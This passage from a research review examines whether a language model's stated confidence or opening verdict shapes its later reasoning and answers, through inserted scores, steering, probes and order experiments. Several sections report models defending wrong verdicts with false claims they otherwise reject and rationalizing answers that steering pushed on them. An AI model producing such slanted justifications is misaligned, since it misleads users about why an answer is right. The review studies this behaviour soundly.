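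These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the level matters when the model chooses it. If every drop of ten points or more had the full effect of an inserted score of 10%, recovery from errors would rise by about 0.087 × 10.2, or 0.9 percentage points, in Llama, by 0.1 points in Qwen, and by nothing in Phi-4. Most real drops are probably much smaller than a fall to 10%, so these estimates are likely to be too high. They cover only differences between levels, so always writing "95%" could still change the answers compared with writing no score.

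Li and colleagues report results that bear on this last possibility. They tested several ways of obtaining confidence from Qwen2.5 models that they had trained by reinforcement learning to be accurate on mathematics, with no reward for good confidence scores. In one condition, the model wrote a confidence score and then answered. In three others, the model didn't have to declare anything because confidence came from the probability of the question's words, a second model or a small network that read the activations. Those three conditions have identical accuracy, so they appear to share one set of answers. Li and colleagues use these results to compare the quality of the confidence estimates and don't discuss the differences in accuracy.

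| Model size | Task | Accuracy with a score first | Accuracy with confidence read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Mathematics | 30.89% | 39.40% |
| 1.5B | Code | 39.00% | 57.15% |
| 1.5B | Factual questions | 16.77% | 19.79% |
| 3B | Mathematics | 42.86% | 46.53% |
| 3B | Code | 34.58% | 69.03% |
| 3B | Factual questions | 23.92% | 26.01% |
| 7B | Mathematics | 51.50% | 50.23% |
| 7B | Code | 76.10% | 76.58% |
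| 7B | Factual questions | 30.74% | 31.38% |

Declaring confidence first appears to halve the 3B model's accuracy on code and to make almost no difference to the 7B model. The detailed results give several reasons to treat these findings with caution.

Most of the 3B model's loss on code came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where its accuracy was 20.12% with a score first and 70.73% without. On MBPP, the other code benchmark, it was 49.03% with a score first and 67.32% without. Before the accuracy training, the same model also wrote a score first and still averaged 63.78% on code, so a 3B model can write working programs after opening with a score. The training on mathematics, or its combination with the required format, seems to have caused the drop.

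Li and colleagues do not say whether the same checkpoint (a trained copy of the model) produced both columns. If they trained one copy with the confidence format and another without it, the columns differ in training as well as in the declaration. Two of their reported results for Llama3-8B also contradict each other, so at least one must be a mistake. The summary gives the model's code accuracy as 44.55% with a score first and 61.48% without, but the breakdown by benchmark lists the same accuracies in both conditions, and they average 44.55%.

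Malformed responses explain only part of the differences. Li and colleagues report that the 1.5B model produced a valid score about 99% of the time on MBPP, yet its accuracy was 42.02% with a score first and 57.59% without. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it produced a valid score 91% of the time, and its accuracy was 66.94% with a score first and 80.06% without. Even if the grader marked every response without a valid score as wrong, that would account for at most 9 of the 13 points on GSM8K. However, the grader may still have failed to extract the answer after a valid score, especially when the answer was a program. Li and colleagues don't report these rates for the 3B model.

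Most of the 3B model's difference in mathematics comes from two small sets of 30 competition problems, on which it solved three problems in total when it gave a confidence score first and seven when it did not. Its accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. A 7B model that Li and colleagues trained on code instead of mathematics was 2 to 4 points less accurate in all three areas when it gave a confidence score first, so the nearly equal accuracy found at 7B may not be general either.

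This is weak evidence that stating confidence first harms small models' answers, and even weaker evidence that it doesn't harm larger models' answers. Testing a single checkpoint with and without the confidence request would resolve most of the uncertainty.

### Confidence directions in the network

Miao and Ungar's study of activations offers a possible mechanism for such harm. Their joint prompt is confidence-first, asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and then solve a problem. A second prompt asks only for the rating and tells the model not to solve the problem.

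For each prompt, they recorded the activations at every layer of the network and sorted them in two ways, by how confident the model said it was and by how accurate it was. The difference between the group averages gives a direction for each:

confidence direction = mean activation at high stated confidence − mean activation at low stated confidence

accuracy direction = mean activation at high accuracy − mean activation at low accuracy

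They then compared the two directions by their cosine similarity:

cosine = (confidence direction · accuracy direction) ÷ (length of the first × length of the second)

The cosines given in the first section, +0.26 (layer 21, confidence-only prompt) and −0.63 (layer 15, joint prompt), come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each is the extreme value across layers for its prompt, so the difference between them overstates the contrast within any one layer. The negative sign with the joint prompt is more robust, because the directions opposed each other at every layer.

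Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging confidence, but that is hard to reconcile with their method. They say they use activations from the last token of the prompt throughout, before the model has written a score or begun to reason. The −0.63 must therefore come from the prompt, which tells the model to do both tasks, and can't be an effect of the stated confidence level.

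The cosine between two such directions is also of little use for telling whether stating confidence changes the model's answers. Suppose a model solves algebra better than geometry but states higher confidence on geometry. The confidence direction then points from algebra toward geometry and the accuracy direction points the opposite way, so the cosine is strongly negative. The model's confidence is badly misplaced, but it could give exactly the same answers without stating any confidence.

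Steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, gives more direct evidence about behaviour. With the confidence-only prompt, adding the confidence direction raised Qwen's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 66.0% to 92.5%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 29.3%. With the joint prompt, Miao and Ungar report that accuracy fell more as they shifted the stated confidence further, but they give no figures for the loss.

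This doesn't show that the written score caused the errors. Miao and Ungar added the direction at every token of the response, so it disturbed the solution as well as the score. In their confidence-only experiments, the added vector was three-quarters as long as an average activation for the shifts just quoted, and up to twice as long in other runs. Adding a random vector of the same length would show whether any vector that long reduces accuracy. A better test would steer only until the model has written its score, then insert that score into a fresh run with no steering, so that steering could affect the answer only through the score.

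### Confidence and the decision to answer

The strongest causal evidence about internal confidence concerns whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* begins with a test of GPT-4o on 1,000 four-option factual questions. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly when it had to choose. When it could also abstain, it did so on 56.6% of questions, and 69.1% of the answers it gave were correct. An increase of 0.1 in the probability it had given its answer in the first round was associated with a fall of about 12 percentage points in its chance of abstaining in the second.

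To test for causation, the experimenters steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They derived a direction by contrasting questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions where the preference was weak, then added it to the model's activations. Going from the strongest steering toward low confidence to the strongest toward high confidence reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, and accuracy on the questions it answered from 59.2% to 53.7%. The added vectors were at most 6% as long as an average activation, so general disruption of the model is a much less likely explanation here than in Miao and Ungar's experiment.

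It is less clear how much of this is an effect of confidence. The experimenters attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. But they measure confidence by the probabilities of the options. The model picks the most probable option, so a shift in those probabilities is almost the same as a change in the decision. The direction they added might represent willingness to answer as much as confidence in an answer.

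The steered model wrote no confidence score. In a later experiment, the prompt told models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 without writing the number down, and to abstain if it was below a given threshold. The results suggest that models can act on an internal sense of confidence, but not that a model is more likely to decline to answer after writing "20%". Researchers could easily test this with inserted scores, and the result would matter to developers who let their models say "I don't know".

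The internal signals may also be partly separate from the one behind the written score. The network computes the answer's first word at the last token before the answer, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that this position has no causal effect on the score the model states later. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results that point the same way in three 32-billion-parameter models. A direction associated with commitment moved stated confidence by less than one point on average on a 0-to-9 scale, while a direction derived from stated confidence moved it by more than two points in most cases where there was room to move.

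*The Value Axis* (2026) found a more general signal in Qwen3. Steering along a single direction changed both how often the model said a partial solution would succeed and how often it went back to correct itself. The model answered "yes" less often when the question was reversed, so the steering did more than make it agreeable. If such a signal operates without steering, low stated confidence and self-correction would tend to occur together even if the stated score had no effect on the correction. Theron's insertions show that a written score can also trigger correction by itself, since the text before it was the same in every condition.

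### Where direct tests are missing

In small open models working through mathematics problems, the stated confidence level can change the answer. Changing an inserted score from 95% to 10% changed success rates by 3.5 to 22.5 percentage points. When the same models generate their own scores, the scores are so consistently high that the level has little chance to affect the answer. It would have more chance if developers trained the models to be well calibrated, because a calibrated model has to give low scores on hard questions.

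None of the experiments on recent models inserts scores at the very start of a response, before any work, and compares the answers with those that follow a neutral phrase. The recent evidence on inserted scores also comes from models without hidden reasoning, so the size of the effect in current reasoning models is unknown. Among the four models tested, the effect on wrong steps was strongest in the largest, Phi-4, so it is unsafe to assume that the effect fades with size, even though older results from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might suggest it does.

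## Choosing between the verdict first and the reasoning first

A verdict is a stronger declaration than a confidence score because it names the answer. In a verdict-first response, the model writes "yes" or "no" and then explains, while in a reasoning-first response it works through the question in writing before giving its verdict. A model that gives its verdict first may be wrong more often because it has done no written working. It may also use the explanation to defend the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. Only this second problem is a commitment effect, so letting the model reason first may improve the verdict without making the explanation more honest.

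### One question, two kinds of harm

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question "Is 9677 a prime number?" The number is prime. The simplest way to establish this is to divide it by each of the 25 primes up to its square root, about 98.4, and find that every division leaves a remainder.

A model that reasons first can write down the remainders one at a time. To reach the verdict, it then only has to check that none of them is zero.

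A model that gives its verdict first has to get from the question to "yes" or "no" in one pass through the network's layers. It loses the computation it could have done by writing down an intermediate result and using it in the next step. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, cannot solve certain step-by-step problems in one pass once the inputs are large enough, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The theory doesn't settle the case of 9677, because there are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and a large network could have memorized them.

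GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685. After "No", a fluent explanation needs a factorization, and no correct one exists. In symbols:

P(verdict, explanation | question) = P(verdict | question) × P(explanation | question, verdict)

The loss of computation affects P(verdict | question), because the model gives its verdict before writing any reasoning. A commitment effect can only arise in P(explanation | question, verdict), where the explanation may depend on the verdict.

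Either problem can occur without the other. A model might write "No", carry out the divisions correctly and then withdraw its verdict, which would be a loss of computation without commitment. Conversely, a model can identify 7 as prime without any working, but if an experimenter inserts "No" at the start of the response, the model might still give a false reason why 7 is not prime.

In a verdict-first response, the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. Comparing the accuracy of the two orders therefore measures only how written reasoning affects the verdict, not whether the explanation was slanted. To detect commitment, an experimenter has to examine the explanations.

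### Snowballing in ChatGPT and GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions and tested the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available in 2023 on them. In the first set, each question is whether a number is prime, and the correct answer is always yes. In the second, it is whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college, and the correct answer is always no. In the third, it is whether 12 listed flights between cities connect two of those cities, and the correct answer is again always no. A wrong verdict therefore needs a specific false claim to support it, such as a factorization, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list.

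GPT-4 began its response with "yes" or "no" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40% of the time. Whenever the verdict was wrong, the model then justified it. In a new session, Zhang and colleagues asked the same model about the claims in its justification, for example whether 9791 is divisible by 13.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong verdicts | ChatGPT: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong verdicts | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
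|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(The figure of 68.6% may be a slip, since the published count of 98 out of 153 gives 64.1%.)

GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when it saw them alone in a new session, so ignorance can't explain why it made them. A model that believed 13 was a factor of 9791 would also give a wrong verdict and a false explanation, but it would probably accept the claim again in the new session. Something in the first response led GPT-4 to write the false claims, probably its commitment to the verdict it had just given. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing.

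The evidence is still indirect. A model that answered "no" to every follow-up question would have scored 100%, and ruling that out would have required a set of true claims. Checking a factorization is also easier than producing one, so a model might invent factors whenever it has to supply some, even if it has not stated a verdict. The error rates need careful interpretation too, because every question in a set has the same correct verdict. GPT-4 was right 16.6% of the time, far below the 50% it would have reached by guessing, so it must have tended to answer "no" for primes and "yes" for the other two sets. The same tendency to answer "no" would have made it look accurate on composite numbers.

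Inserting the verdict is a more direct test, which Devasier (2026) ran in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* on LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. Such a model starts with a response that is all blanks and usually fills in the positions it is most confident about first, wherever they are. Devasier inserted the wrong verdict on a factual claim, kept it in place, and let the model write the justification around it. The justification contradicted the inserted verdict in 44% of cases and supported it in the other 56%, through faulty logic (37%), invented facts (13%) or other failures (6%). When LLaDA chose its own verdict in the verdict-first format, it was wrong on only about 14% of claims, so the inserted verdict probably caused most of these failures. This shows a commitment effect, but only in one model of an unusual kind. The justifications were also classified by another language model.

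An explanation can also defend a wrong verdict without containing a false statement. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When Claude gave its verdict first, it said no, then mentioned that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986 but argued that the prize was his and not the country's. When it reasoned first, it started from the same fact and concluded yes. Zhang and colleagues' method of checking each claim separately would find nothing wrong with the first explanation except its conclusion.

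When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, average error rates fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. On the prime-number questions, GPT-4's errors fell from 374 to 37. But snowballing persisted. In 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, the response contained a false claim that GPT-4 rejected when asked about it separately. A model can apparently make later steps fit an early mistake in its reasoning, just as it can make them fit a verdict.

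An earlier experiment tested whether the position of the reasoning matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the reasoning came after the answer. Accuracy on school mathematics was about the same as with examples that had no reasoning, and improved only when the reasoning came before the answer.

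Newer models also show signs of snowballing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long factual answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The larger model made fewer unsupported claims overall, but they were more likely to come in runs. Obscure facts about a topic may also come in runs, so this is weaker evidence of commitment than a model rejecting its own claims.

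### Where reasoning first helps

The largest difference between the two orders comes from arithmetic. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 problems, each with three or four numbers hidden among irrelevant sentences in a passage of about 1,000 tokens. The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula, which ranges from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, solved 91.8% of the problems when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first.

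Yu and colleagues also tested LLaDA, which is a useful control because it can put the answer at the top of the page without computing it first. On the simplest sums, it filled in the answer at about step 10 of 256. On the hardest formula, it did so at about step 203, after much of the reasoning was in place. They could also force it to fill in the response from left to right.

| Model | Reasoning-first | Verdict-first | Relative drop |
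|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, most confident position first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17.0% |

(The abstract gives LLaDA's largest drop as 14% and the conclusion gives it as 4%, but neither matches these accuracies.)

LLaDA lost less accuracy when it could compute the answer late, as expected if answering first hurts by cutting out computation. But even when forced to work from left to right, it lost far less than Qwen did. Most of the gap between the two models must therefore come from something other than the order in which LLaDA fills in its tokens, perhaps from differences in training. Results from Dream, a third model, support this. Dream is also a diffusion model, but its developers built it from the weights of a left-to-right model. On school mathematics problems, it lost 46% of its accuracy when the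 answer came first, compared with 67% for Qwen.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports an even larger difference, but is weaker evidence about the effect of order. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 only one question, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, Claude was right in all 20 trials, and in all 100 when Jo repeated the test. The prompt of an interview-coaching product contained the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions, including one to "lead with specifics". With that prompt, Claude was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

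Jo attributes the failures to instructions to state the conclusion first. But the long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and told Claude to act as a job candidate, and either could have led Claude to leave out the reasoning. The two profiles used the same instructions about order, so the difference between 0 and 6 correct answers must have another cause.

One response from a separate manual trial is more informative. It began "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car has to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending that the user drive. The reasoning overturned the opening verdict, although Jo describes it as a rationalization of that verdict. Claude answered wrongly because it hadn't yet worked through the question, but giving that answer didn't commit it to the same conclusion later. The correction comes too late for a person who reads only the first line, who is still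 misled.

### Where order matters little or reasoning does harm

Many tasks show no effect comparable to the one on arithmetic. Xie had four models answer multiple-choice questions in both orders, verdict first and reasoning first. The results below are for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Verdict-first | Reasoning-first | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
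| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.4% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71.8% | 73.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0% | 65.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.6% | 61.3% | 79.1% |

Accuracy differed by less than four points between the two orders, although 10% to 26% of the answers changed. Across all four of Xie's datasets, 66% to 90% of questions got the same answer in both orders. Xie treats a changed answer as a sign of unreliable reasoning, but ran each order only once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that includes mathematics and science, accuracy was higher with the reasoning first, by 2.2 points for Claude, 5.5 for Gemini and 5.7 for Llama.

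Order also made little difference to fact verification. Devasier gave models 500 real-world claims, with the relevant evidence in the prompt, and asked whether each was true. Llama 3.1 8B was right 69.7% of the time with the verdict first and 72.5% with the reasoning first. Each figure comes from a single run, and a 2.8-point gap on 500 claims could easily be due to chance. Earlier, *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found significant differences for GPT-4 on three of five datasets, mostly favouring the verdict first, and none for Gemini 1.5.

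LLaDA's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9% when Devasier prevented it from filling in the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place. LLaDA had often reached the right verdict early and then changed it as the justification grew. The delay also disrupts the order in which the model would otherwise fill in the text, which might lower accuracy by itself. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) has a design that could separate these effects, because it compares delaying the answer with delaying a word of the reasoning for the same number of steps.

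The strongest claims against reasoning first come from research on models that interpret images. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 9,990 images from the Middle East and North Africa with one true statement and two plausible false ones. Its main measure is how often a model that accepted the true statement about an image also got at least one of the false statements wrong. The table gives this error rate for Modern Standard Arabic, along with an overall score (F1) that reflects accuracy on both true and false statements.

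| Model | Error rate, verdict-first | Error rate, reasoning-first | F1, verdict-first | F1, reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIN | 35% | 66% | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 11% | 34% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11% | 15% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27% | 23% | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Mousi and colleagues conclude that reasoning first consistently increases these errors, but Gemma is an exception in every language they tested. With the reasoning first, Fanar accepted more of the false statements but also more of the true ones (77% instead of 64%), so it answered "true" more often without becoming less accurate overall. Only AIN, a model specialized in Arabic, clearly got worse, on both true and false statements.

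In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL judged a statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a photographed dish. With the verdict first, it said the statement was true. With the reasoning first, it recognized the star anise in the picture but said the statement was false because the spice is more typical of South and East Asian cooking. Mousi and colleagues count this as an error because the model relied on something other than what the image shows. But the statement makes both claims, so the second response could be the more careful reading. In a clearer case from Xie, Claude was asked when to watch out for vampires. With the verdict first, it said that vampires aren't real, but with the reasoning first, it got drawn into the details of vampire legends.

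Changing the order can help one model and hurt another on the same task. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, asked two 7-billion-parameter models whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. On the contradictions, Qwen-VL scored 79.2 with the reasoning first and 52.1 with the verdict first, while LLaVA scored 62.4 and 75.6. Training the models on examples in both orders reduced the difference to 1.0 point for Qwen-VL and 2.9 for LLaVA.

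A large effect of order may also reflect a change in bias. In another of their tests, Qwen-VL picked which of two images matched a caption. When the first image was correct, it was right 71.5% of the time with the reasoning first and 42.5% with the verdict first. When the second image was correct, the figures were 55.5% and 82.5%. The averages are nearly equal, at 63.5% and 62.5%, so putting the verdict first made Qwen-VL favour the second image without making it noticeably worse at the task.

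*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a system for judging statements about images, reports that putting the verdict first lowered the error measure from 0.092 to 0.050 in the main 7-billion-parameter system. Reasoning first produced more malformed responses, which a grader may count as wrong, but these explain very little of the difference. In one model, 16 of 500 reasoning-first responses ran out of space before giving an answer, and leaving out the unreadable responses lowered the error only from 0.098 to 0.093.

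### Predicting which order is better

These results fit together if reasoning does two things to a verdict: it repairs some that would have been wrong and spoils some that would have been right. Let *a* be the model's accuracy when it gives the verdict at once, *r* the share of wrong verdicts that reasoning would repair, and *s* the share of right verdicts that it would spoil. Then:

accuracy with reasoning first − accuracy with verdict first = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *s*

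Suppose reasoning first makes 5% of a model's right verdicts wrong. If the model is right 30% of the time without reasoning, it loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and reasoning has to correct only about 2% of the wrong verdicts to offset this. If the model is right 90% of the time, it loses 4.5 points, and reasoning has to correct 45% of the wrong verdicts.

The most useful predictor of how much reasoning first will help is therefore whether the answer depends on a chain of steps that the model cannot do without writing them out. Arithmetic on hidden numbers and searching for connecting flights are examples. Accuracy on these tasks is low without reasoning, and each written step is easy, so reasoning first improves accuracy a lot. Recalling a fact, recognizing an object or comparing a claim with evidence in the prompt takes few steps, so there is less room for improvement.

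The risk that reasoning first will spoil a right verdict depends on how much room the question leaves for interpretation. The factors of a number are fixed, but a model that reasons first can argue either way about whether a country has "won" a prize or a spice is "commonly used". The risk also depends on how well the model reasons in the required language and format. Poor reasoning in Arabic would explain AIN's losses, although Mousi and colleagues did not test this.

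Reasoning first helps some models and harms others. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that in driving and robotics, reasoning before acting helped weaker models but made no difference to stronger ones or harmed them. The formula predicts this, since a stronger model has fewer wrong decisions to correct and more right ones to spoil. The decisions did depend on the reasoning, because when Lin and colleagues replaced a driving model's reasoning with an incorrect version, its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Their models that decided first did better than those that reasoned first, but the two groups were also trained differently. On visual questions, *PRISM-Bench* (2025) found that reasoning first, compared with giving only an answer, lowered Qwen 3.5-VL's score by about 4 points and raised MiMo VL's by almost 9.

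### Verdicts that follow hidden reasoning

A reasoning model can carry out all 25 divisions before it starts its visible response. Putting "yes" at the top of that response should then reduce accuracy little, if at all, because the model has already worked out the answer.

Direct tests of this are scarce. Devasier ran Qwen3-8B with hidden reasoning switched on, and it was right 89.5% of the time with the verdict first and 88.0% with the visible reasoning first, a difference of seven or eight claims out of 500. This result fits the prediction but hardly tests it, because Llama showed little effect of order on the same claims without any hidden reasoning, and Devasier did not run Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off. A better test would run one model with and without hidden reasoning on the arithmetic problems of Yu and colleagues, where Qwen2.5 lost 62 points.

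A model can still commit to an answer during hidden reasoning, because it writes that reasoning in order too. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) interrupted models at intervals while they solved search problems, and found that they committed to their final solution gradually, over much of the reasoning. Commitment rose most visibly when the model tried its first value, by 11 points in gpt-oss-20b and 44 points in Qwen3-1.7B. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B was more likely to reach a wrong answer when its first step was wrong, although hard problems could cause both errors.

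The visible explanation may still be slanted toward the visible verdict. After sound hidden reasoning, the model has a correct argument to draw on and less need to invent one. But if the hidden reasoning was inconclusive, stating a firm verdict first could lead the model to leave its doubts out of the explanation. An experimenter could test for slanting on an open model by inserting a wrong verdict after complete and correct hidden reasoning, then counting how often the model defends that verdict in its explanation.

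Some responses have no hidden reasoning. In Jo's experiment, setting the temperature switched off Claude's extended thinking, so every answer about the car wash came without it. Current models may also skip hidden reasoning on requests that seem easy, such as whether to walk or drive 100 metres. On such questions, a verdict-first format can still reduce accuracy, even in a model that would have found the right answer after reasoning.

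## Telling a binding declaration from a report of a settled answer

Experimenters can change a model's answer by writing a score or verdict into its response. But in ordinary use the model writes its own declaration, and it may have already settled on an answer by then. A model that opens with "99% confident" when asked for the capital of France would presumably have answered Paris whatever number it wrote first. If most declarations are like this one, they report a settled answer without affecting it.

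Researchers assess this objection by looking for signs of the answer inside the model before it appears in the text. Such signs are not enough on their own, because an early leaning toward an answer could still change in response to what the model writes next.

### How researchers detect an early answer

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's eventual answer from its activations at an earlier point. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) did this with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four sets of yes/no questions, using the activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. The probes predicted the answer almost perfectly when the question was whether a sentence contained an anachronism (AUROC of at least 0.988), but much less well for logical deductions (0.69 to 0.88).

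A good probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer. It doesn't show that the model has chosen the answer or will use that information. For example, a sentence that puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima contains an obvious clue to the answer, and a probe might detect only that clue. Cox and colleagues think their probes pick up general concepts such as "impossible".

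Another method is forced answering, in which the experimenter cuts off the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. If the answer matches the one the model gives after its full reasoning, the rest of the reasoning wasn't needed to reach it. But the forced answer may only be a guess that the model would have later revised. A verdict-first prompt is a forced answer with no visible reasoning, so this method also indicates how often verdict-first and reasoning-first responses would agree.

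In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) forced a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events to answer before any reasoning. The forced answer matched its usual answer on 67% of questions, and its stated confidence barely depended on the reasoning. The researchers describe the forecasts as largely fixed in advance, but a third of the answers differed, though some of those would probably also differ between two ordinary runs.

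Probes and forced answers provide only observational evidence, so Cox and colleagues tested for causation by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. This reversed answers more often than adding equally long vectors in unrelated directions. In one case, a model pushed toward "yes" justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, they kept adding the vector while the model wrote its final answer, so the vector may have changed the answer directly rather than by changing an earlier decision.

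The same intervention had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, even for anachronisms, where a probe could predict the model's answer with an AUROC above 0.9. A direction in the activations can therefore predict an answer while having little effect on it.

### A definition of commitment

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment without a probe. At each token before the verdict, they compute how likely the model would be to continue with each possible verdict, using wordings fixed in advance such as "Verdict: yes". For a yes/no question, they take the difference:

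δ = log P("yes" wording | text so far) − log P("no" wording | text so far)

A δ of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a δ of 2 gives "yes" 88% of their combined probability. The model commits at the earliest point where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 and the favoured answer doesn't change before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens from that point to the verdict.

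In this invented example, the model writes "yes" at token 43:

| Token | δ | Share for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 20 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 30 | +2.6 | 93% |
| 40 | +4.0 | 98% |

If δ first reaches 2 at token 30, that is the commitment time and the lead is 13 tokens. The model's strong preference for "no" at token 10 doesn't count because it later reversed. Commitment in this sense can only be identified afterward.

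Stopping a model partway through a response generated at temperature zero and letting it continue at the same temperature can't show when it settled on an answer. The continuation always reproduces the rest of the response, so the model would reach the same answer from the first token even if it only worked that answer out in the last line. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of both verdicts at each point.

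The experiments tested Qwen3-4B on simple arithmetic. In the main task, the model said whether the sum of four numbers was even, filling in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, its parity and the verdict. The verdict came after about 43 tokens, and the average lead was 17 tokens. The lead was 17 to 20 tokens when the prompt's wording or the words for "yes" and "no" were changed, and 31 in a task comparing two sums. In eight cases the model committed early to a wrong answer, so δ tracks the answer the model will give, not the correct one.

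These leads are weaker evidence of an early decision than they look. The template's fourth line already contains "even" or "odd", which reveals the verdict before the fifth line. In a stricter replication, the lead on the parity questions fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens, little more than the length of the verdict line's label. The lead on comparisons remained longer, at 13.7 tokens.

Earlier preferences were often unreliable. Zhang and colleagues predicted the answer from the first strong preference that held for three tokens, and on the parity questions these predictions were right only 51% to 52% of the time. The model's answer seems to have settled once most of the arithmetic was done.

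### The car wash question

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, looked for an early answer to the car wash question from the previous section. Qwen3-8B answered the question 210 times under five system prompts, with and without hidden reasoning. It recommended walking 194 times and driving, the right answer, 10 times. Nine of the ten correct answers came with hidden reasoning, but even with hidden reasoning the model recommended walking in at least 85% of responses under every prompt.

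Hidden reasoning appeared to help more in an earlier run, where Jo had limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which cut off 31 of them before they reached an answer. The apparent benefit mostly disappeared with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

To look for the answer before it appeared, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo gave it activations from 22 responses and asked whether the model that produced them was going to output "walk" or "drive". Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 (68%). It answered "walk" 17% of the time for unrelated prompts, such as recipes and philosophy questions, so it had no general bias toward that word.

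Jo also checked whether the oracle was just picking up words from the text. Eight of the five-token samples contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and the oracle still answered "walk" for five of them. When both words appeared nearby, most of its answers were "walk" for 15 of the 22 responses, compared with one of eight unrelated prompts.

The oracle's answers depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. Given activations that included the recommendation itself, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 responses when Jo named both options, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give.

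Jo calls the results preliminary, since they come from one model, one question, one layer and a small, non-random selection of responses. They are also limited as evidence of commitment before reasoning, because the clearest result comes from just before the recommendation, when any hidden reasoning is already finished. At the start of the response, the oracle's answer was "walk" for only 6 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking. Applying Jo's one-sided test to the difference between that figure and the one for unrelated prompts gives p = 0.15.

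The oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking was the model's default and that reasoning overrode it late. But the oracle may have associated a short trip with walking, regardless of what the model was about to recommend. A useful control would be a similar question on which the model reliably recommends driving, such as one about a car wash ten miles away.

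### When more reasoning stops changing the answer

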